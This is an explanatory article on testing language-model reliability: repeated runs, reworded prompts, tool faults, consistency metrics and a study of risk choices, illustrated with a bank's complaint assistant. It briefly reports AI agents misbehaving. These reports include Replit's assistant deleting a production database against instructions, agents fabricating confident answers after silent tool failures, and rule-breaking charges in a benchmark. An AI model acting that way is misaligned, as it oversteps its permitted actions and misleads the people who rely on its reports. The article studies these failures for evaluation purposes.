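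The technique also separates the variance between questions from the variance across repeated runs of the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, for example, the "Penguins in a Table" task sets word problems about small tables, while "Formal Fallacies" tests whether a model can recognise a valid argument. The models averaged about 83% on both, but results varied more between questions on the penguin task and more between runs of the same question on the logic task. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the penguin task and from repeating the existing questions in the logic task.

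Generalized accuracy is usually the figure that matters to the bank, since next year's complaints won't be the ones in the test. The formula assumes that the test complaints are a random sample of those the assistant will face. A random selection from last year's files comes close, but a set that staff wrote for the test does not, and more runs won't correct for that.

### Rankings that change and averages that don't

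When models perform similarly, their ranking can change from one run to the next. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each test three times at temperature 0.7. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

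The 10 out of 12 figure sounds worse than it is. Eight models make 28 pairs, and one swap between two nearly equal models is enough for a comparison to count as unstable. Stability is also judged against the combined result of the same three runs, so three runs match it by definition. Going from one run to three did not eliminate any of the statistically significant differences between models. The top two models, Grok-4 and o3-mini, scored 79.7% and 77.5%, which is too close to tell which is better.

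More runs did little to settle such cases. Three runs reduced the average standard error from 2.88 points to 2.73, or about 5%. If random variation between runs had been the only source of error, the reduction would have been 42%. Even with five runs, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking at the 95% level. For nearly every model, the data were consistent with two to four places in the table. It would be more honest to publish those ranges than a single order.

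Even these ranges leave out variation caused by the test software. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares 12 models under 26 equally defensible configurations of the software that presents the questions and grades the answers. On average, 85% of the answers a model got credit for were marked wrong under at least one configuration. Counting a single failure in 26 is a strict criterion, but repeated runs under one configuration would not have shown any of this variation.

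Averages can have the opposite fault and look steady while individual answers change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, studied diffusion language models, which fill in the hidden words of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They ran one such model, LLaDA-1.5, ten times on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, changing only the seed. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.8 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 12% of the questions on average.

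The two figures are consistent because an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right, leaving the score unchanged. In the bank's example, two runs would disagree on about 10 of the 100 complaints, but their scores would typically differ by only about 3 points. With a fixed seed, LLaDA-1.5 repeated its answers exactly, and on a programming test the choice of seed made no difference. Fang and colleagues tested two versions from one family of models, so the 12% may not hold for other models, though changes would cancel out with any model.

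Accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. In one of their examples, the right answer was A, but LLaDA chose D in one number format and C in two others, so its score was the same each time. One wrong answer may cost a bank far more than another.

### Measuring spread in free text

Most assistants write sentences, which are harder to count than yes-or-no answers. The simplest measure is exact match, which counts two answers as the same only if every character matches. Word overlap is a looser measure, usually calculated as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

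Nicholson (2026) used both to compare two small models in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*. She ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs, so a lower figure means more repetition.

| Model and temperature | Distinct texts per run | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
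| gpt-4o-mini, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| llama3.1-8b, 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text, so exact match gave no further information. The gap between the models at temperature 0 is hard to interpret because gpt-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers and llama3.1-8b ran alone on a single GPU. This difference in setup may explain the gap as well as the difference between the models does.

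Word overlap can also rate opposite instructions as similar and equivalent ones as different. "Staff must escalate this complaint" and "Staff must not escalate this complaint" share five of six words, for a score of 0.83. "Staff must escalate this complaint" and "Yes, send it to the specialist team" share no words and score zero, though either would lead staff to do the same thing.

Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring the spread. Software usually puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the assistant writes 50 differently worded replies, of which 46 mean "escalate" and 4 mean "don't". Exact match finds no agreement, while the semantic entropy is 0.40 bits. It would be zero if all the replies meant the same, and one bit if they split evenly between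 the two meanings.

The result depends on how the tester groups the replies. If 6 of the 46 replies say "escalate unless the customer withdraws the complaint", a stricter tester might put them in their own group, which would raise the entropy to 0.92 bits. Entropy also does not show which group is correct. The consultancy whose account gave 4 yeses and 46 noes would get the same 0.40 bits as the bank.

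Testers often leave the grouping or grading to a judge model, a language model that assesses another model's outputs, and this adds variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines ratings on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbot replies are safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular replies for another 16.7%. A tester who uses only one judge can't detect either source of variance. For the same budget, using fewer items and a wider mix of judges reduced the standard error by 9%.

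### From a spread to a measure of risk

Banks already have methods for managing models whose results are uncertain. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, adapt these methods to language models in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (October 2026). In their framework, the tester makes many separate runs with the same prompt and settings, sorts the answers into outcomes and calculates the share of each. The tester then changes something, such as the wording, the customer's age or a safeguard in the prompt, and measures how far the shares move.

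One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's share. It is 0.84 between the bank's 92% yes and the consultancy's 8% yes, on a scale where zero means the distributions are identical and one means they have no outcomes in common. It detects the disagreement that entropy missed.

The framework then attaches costs to the outcomes, so two spreads of the same width can carry very different risks. If failing to escalate a serious complaint costs the bank £500 on average, an 8% chance of failure means an expected loss of £40 per serious complaint. If a new instruction in the prompt cuts the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to £10, which makes the instruction 75% effective as a safeguard.

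In one test of this approach, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, was asked for the best music album ever 50 times at each of three temperatures. At temperature 2, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of runs. When it was first told that the person asking disliked that album, the share fell to 4%, so this "safeguard" was about 95% effective.

In the other experiment, the model had to classify a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000. Under the rules in the prompt, the resulting ratio of 40% meant medium risk. The model called the borrower high risk in some runs, and how often depended on the wording of the request. With one wording, it sometimes wrote "High risk", worked out the ratio and then corrected itself. Those replies were wrong if graded on the first line, but every run with that wording was right if graded on the whole reply. A bank whose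 software reads only the first line would need to grade replies on that line.

Results from only 50 runs can vary a lot by chance. As a rough guide, the paper treats a change of more than 0.06 in an album's share as a change in behaviour. But if the true share is 90% both times, two sets of 50 runs will differ by more than 0.06 about a quarter of the time. Outcomes rarer than about 1 in 50 may not appear at all, and ruling them out takes far more runs.

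Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for bank risk managers, makes a similar case for reporting the whole spread. In its example, nineteen of twenty generated reports read well, but one leaves out a company that the rules require it to name. The average looks fine, but the omission is still a problem for the bank. The article recommends that validators report the range, the worst result and how often results fell below the threshold, along with the average. It also warns that performance has deteriorated if very bad results become more common, even when the average holds steady.

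### The customer who gets one answer

Measuring the spread of outputs does little for a customer whose complaint the assistant wrongly dismissed. The bank can tell her that the assistant is right 92% of the time on complaints like hers, but hers was among the other 8%. Another customer with the same complaint may have got the right answer an hour earlier. If the bank has a duty to treat like cases alike, knowing exactly how often it fails does not excuse the failures.

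Making outputs identical would help with part of this. Everyone who sent the same text would get the same answer, and at temperature 0 a lopsided split such as 92 to 8 would often settle on the more common answer. But a deterministic server would also settle on one answer for each of the 20 complaints where the assistant is equally likely to give either. About half of those customers would still get the wrong answer, and rerunning the complaint on appeal would only produce it again.

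The objection does show that an average over many complaints is the wrong figure for an individual. In the example of 100 complaints, the assistant scores 70%, but no customer faces a 70% chance. Sixty are certain to get the right answer, 20 are certain to get the wrong one, and 20 have even odds. Running the assistant repeatedly on each complaint separates these groups by showing how often the answer changes and whether it is right. A single deterministic run can't show which answers are certain and which have even odds.

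The bank can also use the spread while handling a complaint. Suppose it runs the assistant three times on every complaint and takes the majority answer. Where each run has an 8% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 1.8% of the time, but voting doesn't help where each run has a 50% chance of error. A more cautious rule sends the complaint to a member of staff whenever the three runs disagree. Staff then see 75% of the complaints with a 50% error rate, while 12.5% get a wrong answer that no one checks. Staff also see about 22% of the complaints with an 8% error rate. On the 20 complaints that the assistant always gets wrong, all three runs agree, so the customer gets the wrong answer and no one at the bank checks it.

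## The case for testing under changed conditions

Even if the bank ran one complaint 50,000 times, it would learn only how the assistant answers that exact text. Next year's customers will misspell words, put the important fact in the last line, or write in capitals. The systems around the assistant will change too. An update may rename a database field from "customer_id" to "customerId", and the tool that looks up the escalation rules will sometimes time out. On this view, repeating one prompt is too narrow a test because it holds constant the conditions that vary in use.

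In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) asks what share of bookings an AI travel agent would complete over 1,000 runs if users phrased the same request differently and some of its tools failed. In a small test on 20 tasks, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original instructions and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with altered ones. Some of the altered instructions also contained irrelevant details or corrections partway through, so the drop can't be attributed to rewording alone.

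### How to build a perturbation test

The tester chooses a change that shouldn't matter, confirms that it preserves the meaning, runs the system on both versions and compares the results. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It is useful partly because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Even if the bank's experts can't agree whether staff must escalate a complaint, the bank can check whether the assistant gives the same answer when "my husband died" becomes "I lost my husband". The method also works for questions that have no right answer, such as the choices between gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues used.

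Some published tests include changes that should affect an agent's output. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. In each place they removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of it false. Ten recent models lost 21.8% of their average score on a set of professional tasks and 26.4% on a set of software tasks. But only the irrelevant additions leave the agent with the same relevant information. In one case, the researchers deleted a figure that the agent needed to value an acquisition, and the agent could succeed only by asking for it. A lower score there shows how badly an agent copes with missing information, which is worth knowing but is separate from stability.

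Confirming that a reworded question keeps its original meaning takes the most care. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks and discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each version asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the new version each implied the other. People who compared about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Even so, if 4% of rewordings change the meaning, a question with five rewordings has an 18% chance of having at least one that does.

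*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter filter. Two judge models checked 285 reworded prompts against four criteria, and an objection from either model excluded the prompt. The researchers read 50 of the remaining 262 and found no changes in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rated whether pairs of reworded instructions required the same task, and the average score was only 76 out of 100. Differences in meaning could therefore explain some of the disagreement that the study found. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that if two versions of a prompt require different things, the test will score a model that answers both correctly as unstable.

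The tester also has to allow for random variation. Two runs of the bank's complaint give different results about 15% of the time even when the text is identical, so comparing one run of the original with one run of a rewording isn't enough to show whether the rewording had an effect.

Average scores can hide most of the changes, as they did in Fang and colleagues' reruns. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on several wordings of each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It got 38.3% right with the original wording and 38.4% when they scored its most common result across all the wordings of each question. Yet on 14% of the questions, the most common result differed from the original one, for example changing from right to wrong or from an answer to a refusal to guess. They ran the models at temperature zero to rule out random sampling as the cause, though on a shared server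 that doesn't remove all the variation between runs.

A stricter score counts a question only if the model gets every version right. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists an equivalent measure called worst-case success. For an agent, the tester can compare the state it leaves the database in. In Gupta's test, an agent could take different steps and write a different message, as long as it booked the right flight for the right passenger.

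### Early findings on prompt wording

These tests grew out of work on prompt formats in 2023 and 2024. Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Other studies from the period found that no single format worked best for every model. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a finding that an added space or a polite phrase could change a model's predictions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, replacing the option label "A:" with "(1)" reversed the ranking of four open models.

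Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation came from the grading. Older tests often compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, or searched its output for a fixed pattern, so a right answer in an unexpected form could be marked wrong. The researchers tried 12 prompt templates and graded the answers both with these older methods and with a judge model that checked whether the meaning was right. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across the templates of 28 percentage points with the older grading and half a point with the judge model.

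This is good evidence that the early figures exaggerated the problem, but some of the problem remained. The researchers also had people grade 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest science set, the figure was 48%. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the averages barely moved.

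### Fifteen models under four kinds of test

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined repeated runs with changed conditions. The Princeton University team released the paper in February and revised it for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

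Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models that don't let users set it. The agents then attempted five rewordings of each task, which GPT-4o had written to resemble casual typing, with abbreviations and small mistakes. In another test, each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. In the last test, the data came in a different format. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

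GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the information when it reworded a task, but the protocol had no separate check that it did. One sample task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names France and Paris, so the agent can skip two steps of reasoning. Another sample, from a setting that the main results didn't use, changes three checked bags to three bags. So some rewordings may have made a task easier and others harder.

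The researchers were partly responding to real failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They believe that testing the assistant with reworded tasks would have shown whether it still obeyed the prohibition. This is plausible, but they didn't run the tests on Replit's assistant.

### Scoring consistency

For each task t, let p_t be the share of runs that succeed. With T tasks, outcome consistency is:

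C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed, as with coin flips. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. Two runs of that agent have matching outcomes 82% of the time. Food microbiologists call this figure accordance, and the score is twice the accordance minus 1.

Five runs are too few to measure this accurately. If a task has two equally likely outcomes, five runs can't split evenly between them. Of the 32 possible sequences, 20 split 3–2, for a score of 0.04; 10 split 4–1, for 0.36; and 2 split 5–0, for 1. The average score is 0.2, when it should be 0. The error is smaller for steadier tasks, so erratic agents look closer to steady ones than they are. A tester can correct the error by multiplying the score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

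Rabanser and colleagues credit readers with finding a mistake in the version of the formula they first published. Lassiter and Bent print a different formula for the same measure, apparently that earlier version. With five runs, this version gives about −0.25 to any task with mixed outcomes, whether the agent succeeded once or four times, so a tester who used it would learn only which tasks had mixed outcomes.

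Outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1. Testers therefore also need to measure success, commonly with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time.

Suppose the bank has two assistants, each right on 70% of runs. Assistant A, described earlier, always gets 60 out of 100 complaints right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Assistant B has a 70% chance of getting any complaint right.

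| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Pass@5 | 79% | 99.8% |
| Pass^5 | 61% | 17% |

Pass@5 is the relevant figure for a programmer who can automatically check five attempts and keep one that works. The bank can't tell which of five verdicts is right, so pass^5 is more useful to it. The bank has to calculate pass^5 complaint by complaint, because raising the average accuracy of 70% to the fifth power gives 17% for both assistants, which is far too low for A.

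Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent takes the same steps each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and one when they have nothing in common. The other score compares the order of the actions. If a and b are the two sequences and d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, the score is:

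1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Suppose the bank's agent reads a complaint, checks the rules and escalates. On the next run it checks the rules first, then reads the complaint and escalates. The actions are the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one order into the other takes two substitutions, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The researchers average each score over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

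Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls varies across runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and takes exp(−average). An agent that uses the same amount of each resource on every run scores 1. If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

### Scoring robustness

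The robustness scores are simpler. If Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy under normal conditions and Acc₁ its accuracy after the change, then:

R = min(Acc₁ / Acc₀, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, with separate ratios for rewordings, changed data formats and tool faults. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when the wording changes scores 0.90.

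Because the formula compares two averages, it misses changes that cancel out. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the questions in one benchmark right with the original wording and an average of 18.3% across the different wordings. The model would therefore score a perfect 1, even though its most common result across wordings differed from its original result on 23% of the questions.

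The cap at 1 also lowers the average score. Twenty-six tasks and five runs make only 130 attempts, so chance alone can move the ratio. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts whatever the wording, and the variance between runs of the same task averages 0.1. The ratio then has a standard error of about 0.065. Because the cap reduces any ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves lower ratios unchanged, the agent's average score is about 0.97 even though wording doesn't affect its performance. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a gap of a few hundredths between two models on τ-bench.

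### What the Princeton team found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order.

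The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Outcome consistency and robustness to rewording, which customers would probably notice most, each make up only a ninth of the total. Robustness to tool faults and robustness to changed formats, also a ninth each, were already close to 1 for most models and had little room to rise. The flat trend therefore partly reflects how the researchers built the score, and the low outcome consistency is stronger evidence for their case.

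Rewording affected some models much more than others. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited harm. An agent searching the open web may start with a mistake and compound it with every step. The bank's assistant resembles the airline agent as long as it only has to decide whether to escalate.

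Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula could also produce this result by itself. Suppose a small model always solves 20 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest. Its accuracy is 20% and its consistency is 1. A larger model always solves 50 tasks, including those 20, solves another 30 half the time, and always fails the last 20. Its accuracy is 65%, but its consistency is 0.70. The larger model does at least as well on every task, and pass^5 reflects this, at 51% for the larger model and 20% for the smaller one.

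More encouragingly, recent models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, though on GAIA their ratings were no better than those of earlier models at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. Recent leading models also broke the rules of their tasks less often, as scored by a judge model. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

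### Tool faults that raise no error

Most models also performed well with a tool fault rate of 20%, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures. An agent that made ten calls had a 19% chance of encountering at least one failure. Without the retries, the chance would have been 89%.

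Nine in ten of the faults were also easy to notice, because they were timeouts, error messages, rate limits or lost connections. The rest returned incomplete, garbled or empty data, which an agent can mistake for a real answer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), based on 1,920 trials, reports that whether agents notice a fault depends on whether it produces an explicit error.

When agents don't notice a fault, the results can be much worse. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a fault, and in 6% to 26% they confidently gave a made-up answer. Partial data led to the most made-up answers, in up to 38% of runs. Agents were more likely to report the failure when a tool refused access. If the rules database returned only half of the bank's escalation policy, the assistant might well answer "no" with no sign that anything had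 gone wrong. A good fault test would therefore include plenty of these silent faults and let them reach the agent.

Some faults are in the task itself. *Claw-Eval* (2026) separates random connection errors from problems that its designers wrote into particular tasks. One task includes an emailed request to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people named Zhang. Retrying doesn't help, so the agent has to ask which Zhang to notify.

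### Two objections to measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, which would make separate tests redundant. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently, as assistants A and B do. The bank could find the complaints that A always gets wrong and send them to staff, but B could fail on any complaint.

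Xu and colleagues' results support this reply. On the unaltered professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84%. After the changes, Flash fell to 47% and Pro only to 80%. However, the three most capable of the ten models lost, on average, less than half as much as the others, and with only ten models the researchers couldn't establish a clear trend either way.

The objection is stronger for narrow tasks. An agent that gets each task right 99% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.96 and gets a task right five times in a row 95% of the time. If the bank's assistant reached that level on a representative set of real complaints in customers' own words, separate consistency scores would add little.

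Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. The researchers reply that testers can reweight or drop any measure that doesn't suit the application. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, because testers who choose different weights could rank the same models differently. The bank would probably want consistent verdicts from its assistant and care less about how it words its explanations. It might care about the order of the steps only if an auditor has to follow them.

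### Proving stability instead of sampling it

All of these tests rely on samples, so an assistant that passes with five rewordings could still change its answer on a sixth. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the result. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019.

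Take a classifier that labels photographs. Instead of classifying a photograph once, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p, the result can't change for any alteration to the photograph smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

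Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. For p = 90% it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32. The proof works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. An alteration of size 0.1 can't lower the top label's probability from 90% to below 81%. At the certified radius, that probability could fall to 50%, and another label could become the top one.

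The guarantee covers every alteration within the radius, including any that an attacker might find. The tester still has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 0.62.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 lets a single value change by about a third of its range. If every value in a typical 224-by-224 colour image changes equally, each can move by only about a fifth of one of the 255 brightness steps, which most people wouldn't notice.

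Smoothing doesn't carry over directly to paraphrases, because there is no comparable way to measure the distance between two sentences. Adding a little noise to a pixel produces another valid pixel, but a word like "must" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly hiding words or replacing them with listed synonyms, and the resulting guarantee covers a limited number of word substitutions.

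An ordinary rewording changes far more words than that. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the reworded instructions had an average word overlap of only 0.38. Yet adding a single "not" can reverse an instruction, so a guarantee that allowed enough word changes to cover ordinary rewordings would also cover that addition, and the bank's assistant would have to treat opposite instructions as the same.

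## Are newer models stable enough already?

Stability tests cost money, and a bank might hope to avoid them by waiting for a better model. Extensive testing will be needed only temporarily if models become steadier with each generation without anyone working on it. But if steadiness depends on the task, the bank will have to test its assistant on complaints however good the model gets. The best evidence that models become steadier on their own is the study of gambles by Mikaelson and colleagues, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in November 2026. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found only small reliability gains in agents over two years of model releases.

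### A sure payment or a gamble

In the basic version of the gamble test, a model chooses between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 "Tokens" (play money). The sure payment takes eleven values, from 5 to 15, and the model makes each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. Since the gamble pays 10 on average, a model that maximizes its average payoff gambles when the sure payment is below 10 and takes the payment when it is above 10.

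The researchers fit a curve to the share of runs in which the model takes the sure payment, x:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

The curve crosses 50% at x = −a/b. Economists call this value the certainty equivalent. A model that always gambles when the sure payment is 9 and always takes the payment when it is 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so in practice 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. A lower value means the model gives up some of the average payout to avoid risk.

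The researchers measure run-to-run stability as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, which they estimate by simulating fresh sets of answers. They measure stability under prompt changes as the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across versions of the prompt. On both measures, a larger figure means a less stable model. The paper's text reverses this in places and calls Claude Opus 5 the most stable of the leading models, when its figures are the worst.

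### Steadier with each generation

Mikaelson and colleagues compared fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether all eleven payments appeared together, and whether the model gave an explanation before its answer. Both kinds of instability mostly shrank from one generation to the next, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. The researchers couldn't explain the exceptions, which were among the smaller GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 models. The full-size models also moved towards neutrality, with a certainty equivalent of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

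Four leading models from different companies were then tested on a wider set of prompt changes. The 37 structural versions kept the same information but changed the layout or style, for example to legal language or a drill sergeant's orders. The 31 semantic versions added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer." All figures are in play-money tokens.

| Model | Run-to-run standard deviation | Option order | Payments together or separate | Answer format | Structural versions | Semantic versions |
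|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Three of the four models' answers hardly changed. Opus 5 was less steady, though its run-to-run standard deviation is still under a third of the gap between neighbouring payments. Some of its changes may be reasonable, because one added sentence says that most people choose the certain amount, and a model could take that as advice. But swapping the order of the options adds no information, and it still moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost a full token.

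The two rewording columns leave out the fifth of the versions that varied most, so a zero there doesn't mean that every rewording left the model's choices unchanged. About seven of the 37 structural versions could have changed a model's choices without affecting the figure, and a bank would most want to see those versions. The comparison across OpenAI's generations didn't include these rewordings, so its trend applies only to changes in format and order.

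Results from Faghih and colleagues help fill that gap for models up to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. This table shows the percentage of questions on which the most common result across rewordings differed from the result with the original wording. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and the other two question sets test mathematics.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
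|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.8 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 16.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Newer OpenAI models were also less affected by rewording. Among six sizes of Qwen 3, an open-weight model, the larger ones were generally steadier. Reasoning at length helped too, but neither it nor larger size removed the problem. GPT-4.1 still gave conflicting results for different wordings of 15% of the GSM8K questions, which are school mathematics problems.

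### One rule, one answer

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are steady because they apply a single rule. A model that calculates the average and picks the larger number gives the same answer however the prompt describes the gamble, because half of 20 is always 10. A model that chooses based on an attitude to risk, or imitates people who do, is easier to sway. This explanation fits the older models' results. They came closer to neutrality when they saw all the payments together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

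A second set of tests suggests that the rule doesn't have to be about averages. The researchers wrote realistic scenarios in which models tended to avoid risk. In some, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, so a model could follow an equally clear rule like "never let the bridge close." In others, the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the model had to decide how much that mattered. On a scale where 0 is the worst outcome and 1 the best, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three scenarios with a stated threshold, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three without one. Models avoided risk to a similar degree in both groups, so calculating averages can't explain why the threshold scenarios were steadier.

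Three scenarios of each kind is a small sample. In some of the unsteady scenarios, including one about farming policy, most of the change in the answers came from adding an instruction to maximize a particular quantity. That instruction settles the question the scenario had left open, so a model that changes its answer may just be following it.

The models' written explanations are further evidence. The researchers had judge models read 13,538 replies in which older and newer models had chosen the option with the lower average. Most of the older models had calculated the average correctly but then chose based on the story. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This change is large, though the researchers acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always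 show how a model reached its answer.

It also makes the extra stability look less attractive. In one scenario, an AI system can accept a guaranteed 34 decisions per 100 without human review, or gamble on getting either 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Opus 5 was offered the same gamble against a guarantee of only 14, but it chose the guarantee and argued that human oversight would catch its errors. A bank's assistant that escalated every claim over £500 and no others would be extremely stable, but it would fail to escalate a bereaved customer's £40 claim.

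### Stakes and refusals

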